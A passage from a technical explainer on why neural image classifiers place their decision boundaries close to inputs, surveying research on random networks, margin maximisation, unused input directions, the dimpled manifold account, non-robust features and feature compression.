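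They then cut along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The resulting set contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. Errors were a hundred times rarer than with the previous cut but almost eighty times closer, the effect that Tanay and Griffin describe. The robust CIFAR-10 network that Yang's team trained also suggests that having 3,072 inputs does not by itself force the boundary close to the images.

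## Judge what gradient descent contributes

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data. Yang's team found one that keeps the boundary at least 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale from nearly every CIFAR-10 image, yet standard training produces networks with a much closer boundary. This may be partly because training does not fully erase the random starting weights, and partly because of the kind of solution gradient descent approaches when it runs for a long time. Proofs establish both effects for small networks and simple data, but the evidence for photographs is weaker.

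Researchers can isolate the effect of gradient descent by comparing it with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a draw happens to fit the training data. If the resulting networks behaved like trained ones, gradient descent would explain little of that behaviour. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe conflicting experiments. One team found that both methods gave about the same accuracy on new data, while another found gradient descent better, especially in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues prove that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check improves with depth but gets worse with width, until it does no better than a single random draw. These results concern accuracy. For boundary distance, the usual baseline is an untrained network.

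### Untrained networks

This example uses a network with *d* inputs, one hidden layer of *m* ReLU units and a single output. The sign of the output gives the class, so the output corresponds to the difference between two logits. Each hidden weight is random with a typical size of 1/√*d*, and each output weight is 1/√*m* or −1/√*m*.

If the input numbers have a typical size of 1, the input has length √*d* and each hidden sum has a typical size of 1. About half of the units are active, and their contributions partly cancel, which leaves an output of typical size 0.7. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a typical length of 0.7, so if the output is nearly linear, the boundary is about 1 away, however many inputs there are. With 3,072 inputs, the input has length 55, so a change of less than 2% of its length reaches the boundary.

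Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that one gradient step of about this length does flip the sign in random two-layer networks (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, 2021). They built on work by Daniely and Shacham, who had covered networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri removed that restriction for networks of any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another (*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, 2021). Their proof works because such networks compute functions very close to linear. Montanari and Wu extended the result to other activation functions (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022).

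A close boundary is therefore the normal starting point, but training changes the distance. In Mickisch's measurements, the boundary was very close to the inputs before training, moved away during the first epoch, and then slowly moved closer again. An explanation of the final distance has to cover these changes during training as well as the starting point.

### Where long training leads

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved where long training leads under two conditions. First, the loss must at some point fall below a threshold low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Second, multiplying all the weights by a positive number *c* must multiply the output by *c<sup>L</sup>* for some fixed *L*. ReLU networks meet the second condition, with *L* equal to the number of layers, if they have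 no biases after the first layer. The small network from the earlier sections fails it only because of the constant 1 in the logit *A*. Doubling all its weights and biases multiplies every other term in the logits by four, but this constant by only two.

The theorem concerns the weight-space margin,

*q*<sub>min</sub> / ‖*θ*‖<sup>*L*</sup>,

where *q*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest logit gap on the training data and ‖*θ*‖ is the L2 length of the list of all weights. Scaling up the weights multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so it cannot raise the margin. Lyu and Li show that once the two conditions hold, a smoothed version of this margin never falls again. The loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, added that the proportions between the weights settle down.

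The margin rises because the smallest gaps come to dominate the loss. If two examples have gaps of 10 and 12, their losses are about *e*<sup>−10</sup> and *e*<sup>−12</sup>, so the first contributes about seven times as much to the loss. Once the weights have grown enough to double both gaps, it contributes about 55 times as much. Late in training, almost every step therefore goes toward widening the smallest gaps.

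The weights approach a stationary point of the problem of minimising ‖*θ*‖ while every training example keeps a gap of at least 1. At such a point, no small adjustment of the weights brings a first-order improvement. In a linear classifier, any stationary point is the best solution, but in a deeper network it may not even be the best among nearby solutions. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

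For a linear classifier with score *w · x*, the weight-space margin is the smallest value of |*w · x*| / ‖*w*‖<sub>2</sub> on the training data. This equals the L2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, so maximising the margin also maximises that distance. But the distance depends only on the nearest point, and a few unusual training images were enough to tilt the boundary of Tanay and Griffin's strict support vector machine, which maximises it.

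In a network, the divisor for boundary distance depends on how steeply the gap changes with the input, while the divisor for the weight-space margin depends on the size of all the weights. Networks with weights of equal size can have very different slopes. Lyu and Li link the margin to boundary distance through a Lipschitz bound, so a growing margin improves the guaranteed distance only if the Lipschitz constant of the rescaled network doesn't grow as fast.

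### How much longer training helps

In a very small network, a larger margin does lead to the best possible boundary, but slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with one input and two ReLU units,

ReLU(*w<sub>1</sub>x* + *b<sub>1</sub>*) − ReLU(*w<sub>2</sub>x* + *b<sub>2</sub>*),

trained on two points, −1 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. The team proves that gradient flow reaches it in the limit, and so does ordinary gradient descent.

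The speed follows from what each step leaves unchanged. After a while, each unit is active at only one of the two points. A step then adds the same amount to *w<sub>1</sub>* and *b<sub>1</sub>*, so *w<sub>1</sub>* − *b<sub>1</sub>* stays constant. It lowers *w<sub>2</sub>* by as much as it raises *b<sub>2</sub>*, so *w<sub>2</sub>* + *b<sub>2</sub>* stays constant too. Meanwhile, the point with the smaller gap gets larger steps, which evens out the two gaps. Together, these facts force *b<sub>2</sub>* − *b<sub>1</sub>* towards a fixed number,

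*c* = (*w<sub>1</sub>* − *b<sub>1</sub>* + *w<sub>2</sub>* + *b<sub>2</sub>*) / 2,

calculated from the starting values. The boundary lies at

(*b<sub>2</sub>* − *b<sub>1</sub>*) / (*w<sub>1</sub>* − *w<sub>2</sub>*).

The numerator tends to *c*, and the denominator grows in proportion to ln *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. The boundary's offset from the midpoint therefore shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, unless *c* is zero.

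Suppose *w<sub>1</sub>* starts at 2, *w<sub>2</sub>* at −1 and both biases at zero, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0, the correct position. Training first moves it to about 0.086 after some 450 steps, then slowly back toward 0, reaching 0.064 after 10,000 steps, 0.041 after a million and 0.026 after a billion.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random starting weights and zero biases. Only 2,368 runs trained successfully. The others started with at least one weight of the wrong sign and never classified both points correctly. In every successful run the two gaps evened out, mostly within a few hundred thousand steps. In about a tenth of these runs, *c* was at least 1 in size, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the midpoint would take more than 10<sup>40</sup> steps.

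The team calls this prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact midpoint, but the remaining offset is small. By their formula, *c* is below 0.38 in half of the successful runs, and after 300,000 steps such a run typically has an offset of no more than about 0.035. The boundary is then at 96% or more of the best possible distance. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, standard training leaves the boundary at less than a third of the halfway distance between even the two closest images of different classes. Slow convergence limits the benefit of longer training, but it does not alone explain boundaries that close. The team thinks larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but unproved.

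Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, increasing the step size as the loss fell because the gradient otherwise becomes too small to make progress. Between epoch 38 and epoch 10,000, the loss fell from about 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−882</sup> and the weight-space margin grew 21-fold. Robust accuracy against L2 attacks rose on both training and test images, and it still rose when the researchers varied the attack's settings. Over the last 9,000 epochs, the margin more than doubled, but robust accuracy improved little at some attack sizes. Test accuracy slipped from 99.3% to 99.1%.

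Mickisch's team saw distances shrink over 40 epochs of ordinary training, while the networks were still correcting errors. Lyu and Li began measuring only after the network had fitted every training image, so both observations can hold even though they seem to conflict. Ordinary training also stops long before the loss reaches 10<sup>−882</sup>.

### When a larger margin brings the boundary closer

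*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the weight-space margin and the boundary distance conflict. For a network with 100 inputs, the example has 100 training points, each with the value 10 at one input and 0 at the others. Half of the points are in the positive class and half are in the negative class.

Each network in the table outputs exactly 1 at every positive point and −1 at every negative one. The output weights are all 1 or −1. Vardi and colleagues compare the two networks that have one unit per point. The network with one unit per class extends the same idea.

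| Network | Each hidden unit | Sum of squared weights and biases | Shortest change that flips a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with a bias | ReLU(0.2*x<sub>j</sub>* − 1) | 204 | 7.07 |
| One unit per point, no bias | ReLU(0.1*x<sub>j</sub>*) | 101 | 1.40 |
| One unit per class | ReLU(0.1 × the sum of the class's 50 inputs) | 3 | 1.00 |

All the logit gaps equal 1, so a smaller sum of squares means a larger weight-space margin. The network with one unit per class has by far the largest margin and the boundary closest to the data points. The network with biases has the smallest margin, and its boundary is as far from them as possible, halfway between opposite classes.

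The biases account for the difference between the two larger networks. A bias of −1 keeps a unit switched off until its input exceeds 5, so small changes to the other 99 inputs have no effect on the output. Without the bias, every other unit is exactly at the point where it switches on. Raising the 50 inputs of the opposite class by 0.2 each then adds 0.02 to each of 50 units, which together cancel the output of 1. The biases protect the points from such small changes, but they add to the size of the weights, so margin maximisation favours removing them.

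Vardi and colleagues prove that this extends beyond one example. Suppose *m* training inputs of length √*d* are nearly perpendicular to one another, and *m* is not too large (at most about a third of *d* if they are exactly perpendicular). A network with one hidden unit per input can then keep its boundary at a distance proportional to √*d* from every input. But at every stationary point of the margin problem, a change of length proportional to √(*d*/*m*) is enough to change the predicted class of any of these inputs. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, provided training reaches a low enough loss.

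The harmful direction is the sum of the positive training points minus the sum of the negative ones. It depends only on the data, so the same change works on every point (with its sign reversed for the other class) and on every network that training might reach. In this setting, this explains why a single change can fool a network on many inputs and why adversarial inputs carry over from one network to another.

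In experiments, the same direction worked far outside the conditions of the proof. The team trained networks on random points with 100 to 1,000 inputs until the loss fell below 10<sup>−30</sup>. Some training sets had many more points than inputs. After training, at least 92% of the points were within 10% of the smallest gap, and one change much shorter than √*d* flipped all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks had nothing to learn that would carry over to new points.

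### Clusters and feature averaging

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, filled this gap by studying data that a network can learn. Each example comes from one of *k* clusters, whose centres have length √*d* and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The training set needs only somewhat more than *k* examples, enough to include every cluster. They prove that every network at a stationary point of the margin problem then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. They also prove that a single change to the inputs, with length proportional to √(*d*/*k*), flips the classification of nearly all of them.

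A network with one unit per cluster, each with a suitable bias, also classifies new examples correctly, and changing its output requires moving the input by more than √*d*/8. The same is true of a classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example, if the clusters are tight. A classifier in this setting can therefore be accurate and have a distant boundary, but gradient flow produces an accurate network whose boundary is close to the examples.

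The likely mechanism is feature averaging, in which a unit responds to the average of all its class's features instead of to one of them. The network with one unit per class in the table works this way. It classifies a point by one large input, but its output also responds to small changes in all the other inputs. Frei and colleagues explain their result with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by *d*. Its score at a typical example stays around 1 however many clusters there are, but its slope grows in proportion to √(*k*/*d*), so more clusters bring the boundary closer to the example.

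The proof needs a very large number of input dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and noise as long as the cluster centres, its condition rules out even a single cluster. If the noise has a length of only about 1 and the centres have length 55, the condition allows at most nine clusters, and their centres must be exactly perpendicular. Photographs of cats and trucks do not form clusters like these. The theorem shows that gradient descent can produce boundaries close to the inputs where better ones exist, but not how much it contributes on CIFAR-10.

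A different activation function can reverse the outcome. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the units use a polynomial ReLU, which raises the output of ReLU to a power. The guaranteed distance from an input to the decision boundary is of the same order as the distance between the cluster centres.

The table's network with one unit per point and no bias shows why raising each unit's output to a power helps. If each unit squares its output, the network still outputs 1 or −1 at the training points. Raising 50 inputs by 0.2 each now adds 50 × 0.02² = 0.02 to the opposing side instead of 1, and the shortest change that flips a point grows from 1.40 to 7.07. Squaring nearly eliminates many small contributions but preserves a single large one. This arithmetic shows only that such a network can have a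 distant boundary. Min and Vidal's theorem establishes that gradient flow finds one, for networks with one hidden layer and clustered data. Standard image classifiers don't use this activation function and aren't trained on data of this kind.

### Directions the data do not use

The margin results describe networks after very long training. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found a cause of close boundaries that is present from the first step and is not removed by longer training. This cause applies when the training data do not vary along some directions of the input space.

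If an input number is zero in every training example, the gradients of the first-layer weights on that input are also zero, so those weights keep their random starting values throughout training. They don't affect the network's output on the training data, or on test data where that input is also zero, but an attacker can use them by making the input nonzero.

In this example, a network has 101 inputs. In the data, the first input is 10 for the positive class and −10 for the negative class, and the other 100 are always zero. After training, the network's output is one ReLU unit's value minus another's. The first unit has a weight of 0.1 on the first input and the second has a weight of −0.1, so the output is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. On the 100 unused inputs, both units still have their random starting weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. The two units' weights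 have opposite signs on 50 of these inputs.

An attacker who starts from a positive example changes each of those 50 inputs by 0.2, in the direction that lowers the positive unit's sum and raises the negative unit's sum. The positive unit's sum falls from 1 to 0, and the negative unit's rises from −1 to 0. Any further change in the same direction flips the class. The total change has length 0.2 × √50 = 1.41, and moving the first input slightly as well reduces this to 1.40. An attacker who changed the first input alone, the only meaningful one, would have to change it by 10.

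The general theorem starts from data in a flat subspace, which need not line up with individual inputs. If *ℓ* of the *d* directions are unused and *k* of the *m* hidden units are active at an input, the slope of the output in the unused directions is almost certainly at least

√(*kℓ* / (2*md*)).

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay entirely within those directions and half of the units were active, the slope would be at least 0.48. If the slope also stayed constant, an output of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of about 2.

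A steep slope does not guarantee that the class flips, because units can switch on and off. So the team also proves that a flipping change exists, and that one direction works for every input in the subspace. This second proof needs many more unused directions than hidden units. At the size of CIFAR-10, with 216 used directions, it covers only networks with about eight hidden units. The team attributes this limit to its method of proof. Both proofs also assume that training changes only the first layer.

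Both proposed remedies shrink the leftover weights. The first is to start with smaller weights. In the worked example, when the unused weights are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the shortest change that flips the classification has length 8.2 instead of 1.40, close to the maximum of 10. The second is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the unused weights because nothing pushes them back up, while the gradient maintains the weights needed to fit the data.

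The team tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions and random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space. The more they shrank the first layer's starting weights, the longer the change an attack needed to flip the class, whether it could move anywhere or only in directions the data doesn't use. For attacks restricted to the data's own directions, the length needed hardly changed. Weight decay had a similar effect in tests on a few points in two or three dimensions.

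Weights left over from the start of training are unlikely to be the main cause of close boundaries. Standard recipes for image classifiers commonly include weight decay, which shrinks these weights, yet the resulting boundaries are still close. With the step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005 from the ResNet-50 recipe in the section on training, plain gradient descent halves an unused weight about every 14,000 steps. Adding momentum of 0.9 reduces this to about 1,400 steps, or fewer than four epochs on CIFAR-10. Photographs also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training does adjust the corresponding weights, and it may make them larger if small variations help to tell the classes apart.

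Gradient descent can also ignore directions that contain only noise. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reduced MNIST images to 20 directions, surrounded them with patches of random noise and trained a small convolutional network on the result. As the noise increased, the number of directions in the data rose sharply, but the number in the network's filters stayed close to 20. They also prove a similar result for a simplified model of images, provided the starting weights are small. Their work supports the view that small starting weights keep irrelevant directions out of the network, although they did not measure boundary distance.

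### The dimpled manifold account

Many researchers think natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that gradient descent places the decision boundary very close to this surface.

Images can be represented as red and blue dots on a horizontal sheet of paper floating in a room. In the dimpled manifold account, the decision boundary lies nearly flat along the sheet, rather than standing upright between the red and blue areas as one might expect. It dips slightly below the paper under the red dots and rises slightly above it over the blue ones. Each dot is on the correct side, but a tiny vertical move takes it across the boundary.

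Shamir and colleagues divide training into a quick clinging phase, in which the boundary moves close to the sheet, and a slower dimpling phase, in which it bends around the dots. They argue that each training step pushes the boundary only where a dot is on the wrong side. Whether the boundary starts well above or well below the sheet, the misclassified dots pull it close. A steep vertical slope then lets shallow dimples separate the classes, and these are easier to achieve than sharp bends.

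The account would explain several facts. Adversarial changes are small because the boundary is only a dimple's depth away. They look like noise because they point away from the surface of natural images, so they need not resemble the other class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which takes more training steps and sharper bends in the boundary and may reduce accuracy. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the surface, so the changes should start to resemble the other class. Paiton's team later saw signs of this in an adversarially trained network, including the altered ship image that could pass for a car.

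Shamir and colleagues trained a network on a chessboard pattern of red and blue clusters on a flat sheet in three dimensions, and its boundary had the predicted shape. When they trained two-layer networks on data lying on a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in space, they saw the boundary approach the data within the first few epochs and then form dimples. Melamed and colleagues' later experiments on reduced MNIST digits also fit the account, because moving the boundary away from the data in the unused directions made the network harder to attack overall.

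Two findings count against it as a general explanation. The idea of a clinging phase depends on the boundary starting some distance from the data, but the theorems on random networks show that it is already close to any given input before training begins. Mickisch's measurements, though limited to small greyscale pictures, show the boundary first moving away from the data and approaching it only later.

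The number of directions in which a boundary lies close to an input is also hard to explain with the picture of a sheet. A smooth boundary that lies along a sheet is close in only one direction, straight up or down. Ten classes therefore allow only nine perpendicular directions, as in a linear classifier, far fewer than the fifty that Paiton's team found. To account for the rest, shallow dimples would have to bend much more in the unused directions than the picture suggests.

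The account also does not cover errors on the data surface itself, such as those Gilmer's team found in their experiment with two spheres.

The proof by Melamed and colleagues supports a steep slope away from the data but suggests that the slope has a different origin. In the dimpled manifold account, the slope develops during training because it makes the classes easier to separate. In the proof, the weights that produce the slope are present before training starts, and training never changes them. Melamed and colleagues proved this only for flat data surfaces and left the curved case open.

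## Judge which learned features place the boundary

Leftover random weights can bring the boundary close along directions that carry no information about the class. The boundary may also be close along directions that do carry such information, because photographs may contain faint patterns that predict the class, and standard training uses any pattern that lowers the loss. If a small change to the image can reverse these patterns, it can also reverse the decision. The best evidence for this explanation comes from networks that learned to classify normal photographs from training images whose labels looked wrong to people.

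### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define their terms for two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, which means that

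average of *y f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has changed every input for the worse:

average of min<sub>*δ*</sub> *y f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0,

where *δ* can be any change within the attacker's limit. A useful but non-robust feature has a positive average before the attack and a negative one after it.

A simple example uses images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.1. In one class, a fixed pattern raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.01, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Nobody could see the pattern under the noise, but averaging all 3,072 numbers, with signs that match the pattern, shrinks the noise to 0.1/√3,072 = 0.0018. The average is close to 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, so its sign almost always gives the right class. This feature's usefulness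 is 0.98, just under the maximum of 1. An attacker who may change each number by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, which lowers the usefulness to −2.1.

Suppose the images also contain a coarse pattern whose strength averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. Its sign gives the right class only 84% of the time, but the same attack lowers its usefulness only from 0.71 to 0.60. If the variations are normally distributed, the most accurate weighted sum of the two averages gives the faint pattern about 600 times the weight of the coarse one. Here, tilting the boundary towards the faint pattern improves accuracy on new images, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed tilted boundaries to overfitting.

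### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the visible content no longer matched the label. They

1. trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way,
2. chose a target class for each training image,
3. used 100 steps of PGD to push the image into the target class, with an L2 limit of 0.5 (about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly),
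4. labelled the altered image with the target class,
5. trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs.

In one version the target class was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The next-class version is the stricter test, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every cat a deer and get every normal test image wrong.

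The team repeated both versions on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, with an L2 limit of 3. The table gives the percent accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 11% of the time on nine equally common classes. After training on the next-class version of CIFAR-10, the network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class, which similar-looking images were labeled with in training, for 16.2%. It had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible shapes. When the team made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, the outcome reversed, with 5.8% correct and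 65.5% shifted.

The changes taught a second network to recognise new photographs, which they could not have done if they had exploited only accidental quirks of the first network. At least some of the nearby boundary must therefore come from patterns that help with classification.

### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They started from an adversarially trained network and treated the outputs of its last hidden layer as its features. For each training image, they changed another, randomly chosen image over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same hidden-layer outputs as the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network does not use should keep roughly the values they had in the random image, so they should not help predict the label.

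The team then used standard training on the rebuilt images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with a standard network. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | After attack, L2 limit 0.25 | After attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
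| Standard, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Changing the training images while keeping the loss and training method the same moved the boundary away from many test images. How close standard training places the boundary therefore depends on the data set. However, the gain depended on a network that had already been adversarially trained, and it was much smaller than the gain from adversarial training itself. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and normal photographs. At a limit of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way.

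### Replies and counterexamples

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal Distill that August, describes a weakness in the random-target version. Because the labels are random, the visible features are initially unrelated to them, and a push towards "deer" may add a faint but visible deer-like component that a network can learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier limited to ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the next-class set. The 43.7% result from the next-class set is therefore more reliable than the 63.3% result from the random-target set.

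*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled recognised handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

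In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the new network copies features, and add that it works on new photographs only because those features are useful. This is a good answer for the next-class set, where the label depends only on the original class. The small changes to the images are therefore the only way information about the correct classes could have reached the new network.

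*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the most important reply for boundary distance, constructed adversarial inputs that contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran attacked one ResNet-18 while keeping ten others from being fooled. Each step lowered both the attacked network's loss for the target class and the other networks' average loss for the correct class. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

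Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of change.

| Altered images made with | Correct class on normal test images | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from Nakkiran's changes. Even with ordinary PGD, it predicted the shifted class more often than the correct one, the reverse of the original result. The attack and its limit therefore affect how much a network relies on invisible patterns when visible ones are also available.

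Fitting wrong labels is enough to bring the boundary close, even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran built another data set in which every image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, changed its decision on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network.

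Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial inputs to useful features. They claimed that fixing the "bugs" that cause some adversarial inputs would not remove those that come from useful features. They also noted that a new network learned nothing from changes that fooled only one network, which they saw as support for their view.

Both kinds of adversarial input exist, and the search method determines which kind an attacker finds. Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost every time within the usual limit on perturbation size, so an attacker can cross the boundary close to nearly every image without relying on useful patterns. Neither team measured which kind of crossing is nearest.

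Nakkiran also objects that, under this definition, every data set has non-robust features. Suppose all red dots lie at (0.2, 0.5) and all blue dots at (0.8, 0.5). The horizontal position is a robust feature. Adding 100 times the vertical distance from 0.5 gives a second feature that equals the first at every dot, but a vertical move of about 0.003 reverses it. The definition therefore doesn't separate fragile patterns in the data from fragility that the classifier adds. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, so a new network trained on the attacked images would not recognise normal photographs.

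### Directions that separate the classes

If networks place boundaries where they find useful patterns, the boundary should be close along directions that separate the classes and far away along others. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tested this by restricting DeepFool's search for the boundary to chosen sets of directions. The first test used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. After training, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, 12.4 when the search could combine all 99 noise directions, and 102 when it could use only three random ones.

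The directions that separate classes of real photographs are unknown, so the team divided images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far from them along high ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even, which suggests that the network used fine detail as well.

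Two further experiments support a causal link. The first swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST and ImageNet image, and the pattern of distances largely swapped too in networks trained on the new images. The second removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of the wave patterns. A network trained on these smoothed images had a boundary much farther away along high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 percentage points lower. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified just 27.45% of the smoothed images correctly, so it had relied on fine detail, even though a network can be nearly as accurate without it.

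These results conflict only partly with the finding by Melamed's team that boundaries can be close along directions in which the training data don't vary at all. Training leaves the weights along those directions at their random starting values. The artificial data did vary along the 99 noise directions, so training could adjust the weights along them.

The smoothed photographs are a more direct challenge because they contain no fine detail, yet the boundary was still far away along high frequencies. This may be because a small convolutional filter responds to both coarse and fine patterns, so training on coarse patterns also changes how the network treats fine ones. Melamed's proof covers networks without convolution. The search also tested only one narrow band of frequencies at a time. In the artificial data, combining all 99 noise directions cut the distance from 102 to 12.4, so the boundary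 may also be closer for the photographs when an attacker can combine all the unused frequencies.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on data that allowed two different boundaries. Along one direction, a small feature separated the classes by a narrow gap. Along another, groups of the two classes alternated 10 apart, so a boundary running between them could stay 5 away from every group. The networks used the alternating pattern when the small feature's size was below 0.5, and switched abruptly to a flat boundary through the narrow gap above 0.5. At a feature size of 1, the flat boundary was no more than about 1 from the points, although the alternating boundary would also have classified them all correctly from five times as far away.

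### Deciding from too few features

An example with four dots shows how much such a choice can reduce the distance to the boundary. Two are red, at (9, 1) and (−3, 1), and two are blue, at (3, −1) and (−9, −1). The colours alternate from left to right, so a straight boundary has to rely on vertical position. The best straight boundary is the horizontal axis, which is at a distance of 1 from every dot. But the closest dots of different colours are √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.32 apart, so a zigzag boundary could stay at least about 3.16 from every dot.

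Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to many dimensions in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They argue that networks compress the input into a few combined features, so an attacker needs to change only those features. The distance from an input to the boundary can then be as little as about 1/√*d* of the best possible distance, where *d* is the number of input dimensions.

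In their main linear example, each input is

*x* = *A z*,

where *z* is a list of *d* numbers, each either 1 or −1, and *A* is a *d* by *d* table of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The input is therefore the sum of the columns of *A*, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last column is the class. The data set contains all 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations. The theorem assumes a network without activation functions whose output is exactly 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other.

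Changing any of the first *d* − 1 signs must not change the output, so the network can use only the one direction perpendicular to the first *d* − 1 columns. The last column has a length of about √*d*, but its component in that direction has a typical size of 1. Removing this component from the input brings the score to zero, so the boundary is about 1 away however large *d* is. But the closest inputs from different classes are at least a fixed multiple of √*d* apart, so a classifier that copies the class of the nearest data point has a boundary distance that grows with √*d*.

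The team trained linear networks on data of this kind with *d* = 12. In 18 of the 20 networks that classified every training point correctly, the weights closely matched the theory. For these 18, the distance to the boundary averaged 0.36 times the last column's length, compared with a predicted 0.33.

This theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Requiring outputs of exactly 1 and −1 determines the overall weights of a linear network, so training cannot lead to different ones. The better classifier has a bent boundary, which no linear network can represent. The example therefore shows how much worse a flat boundary can be on such data, but a ReLU network could in principle avoid this disadvantage.

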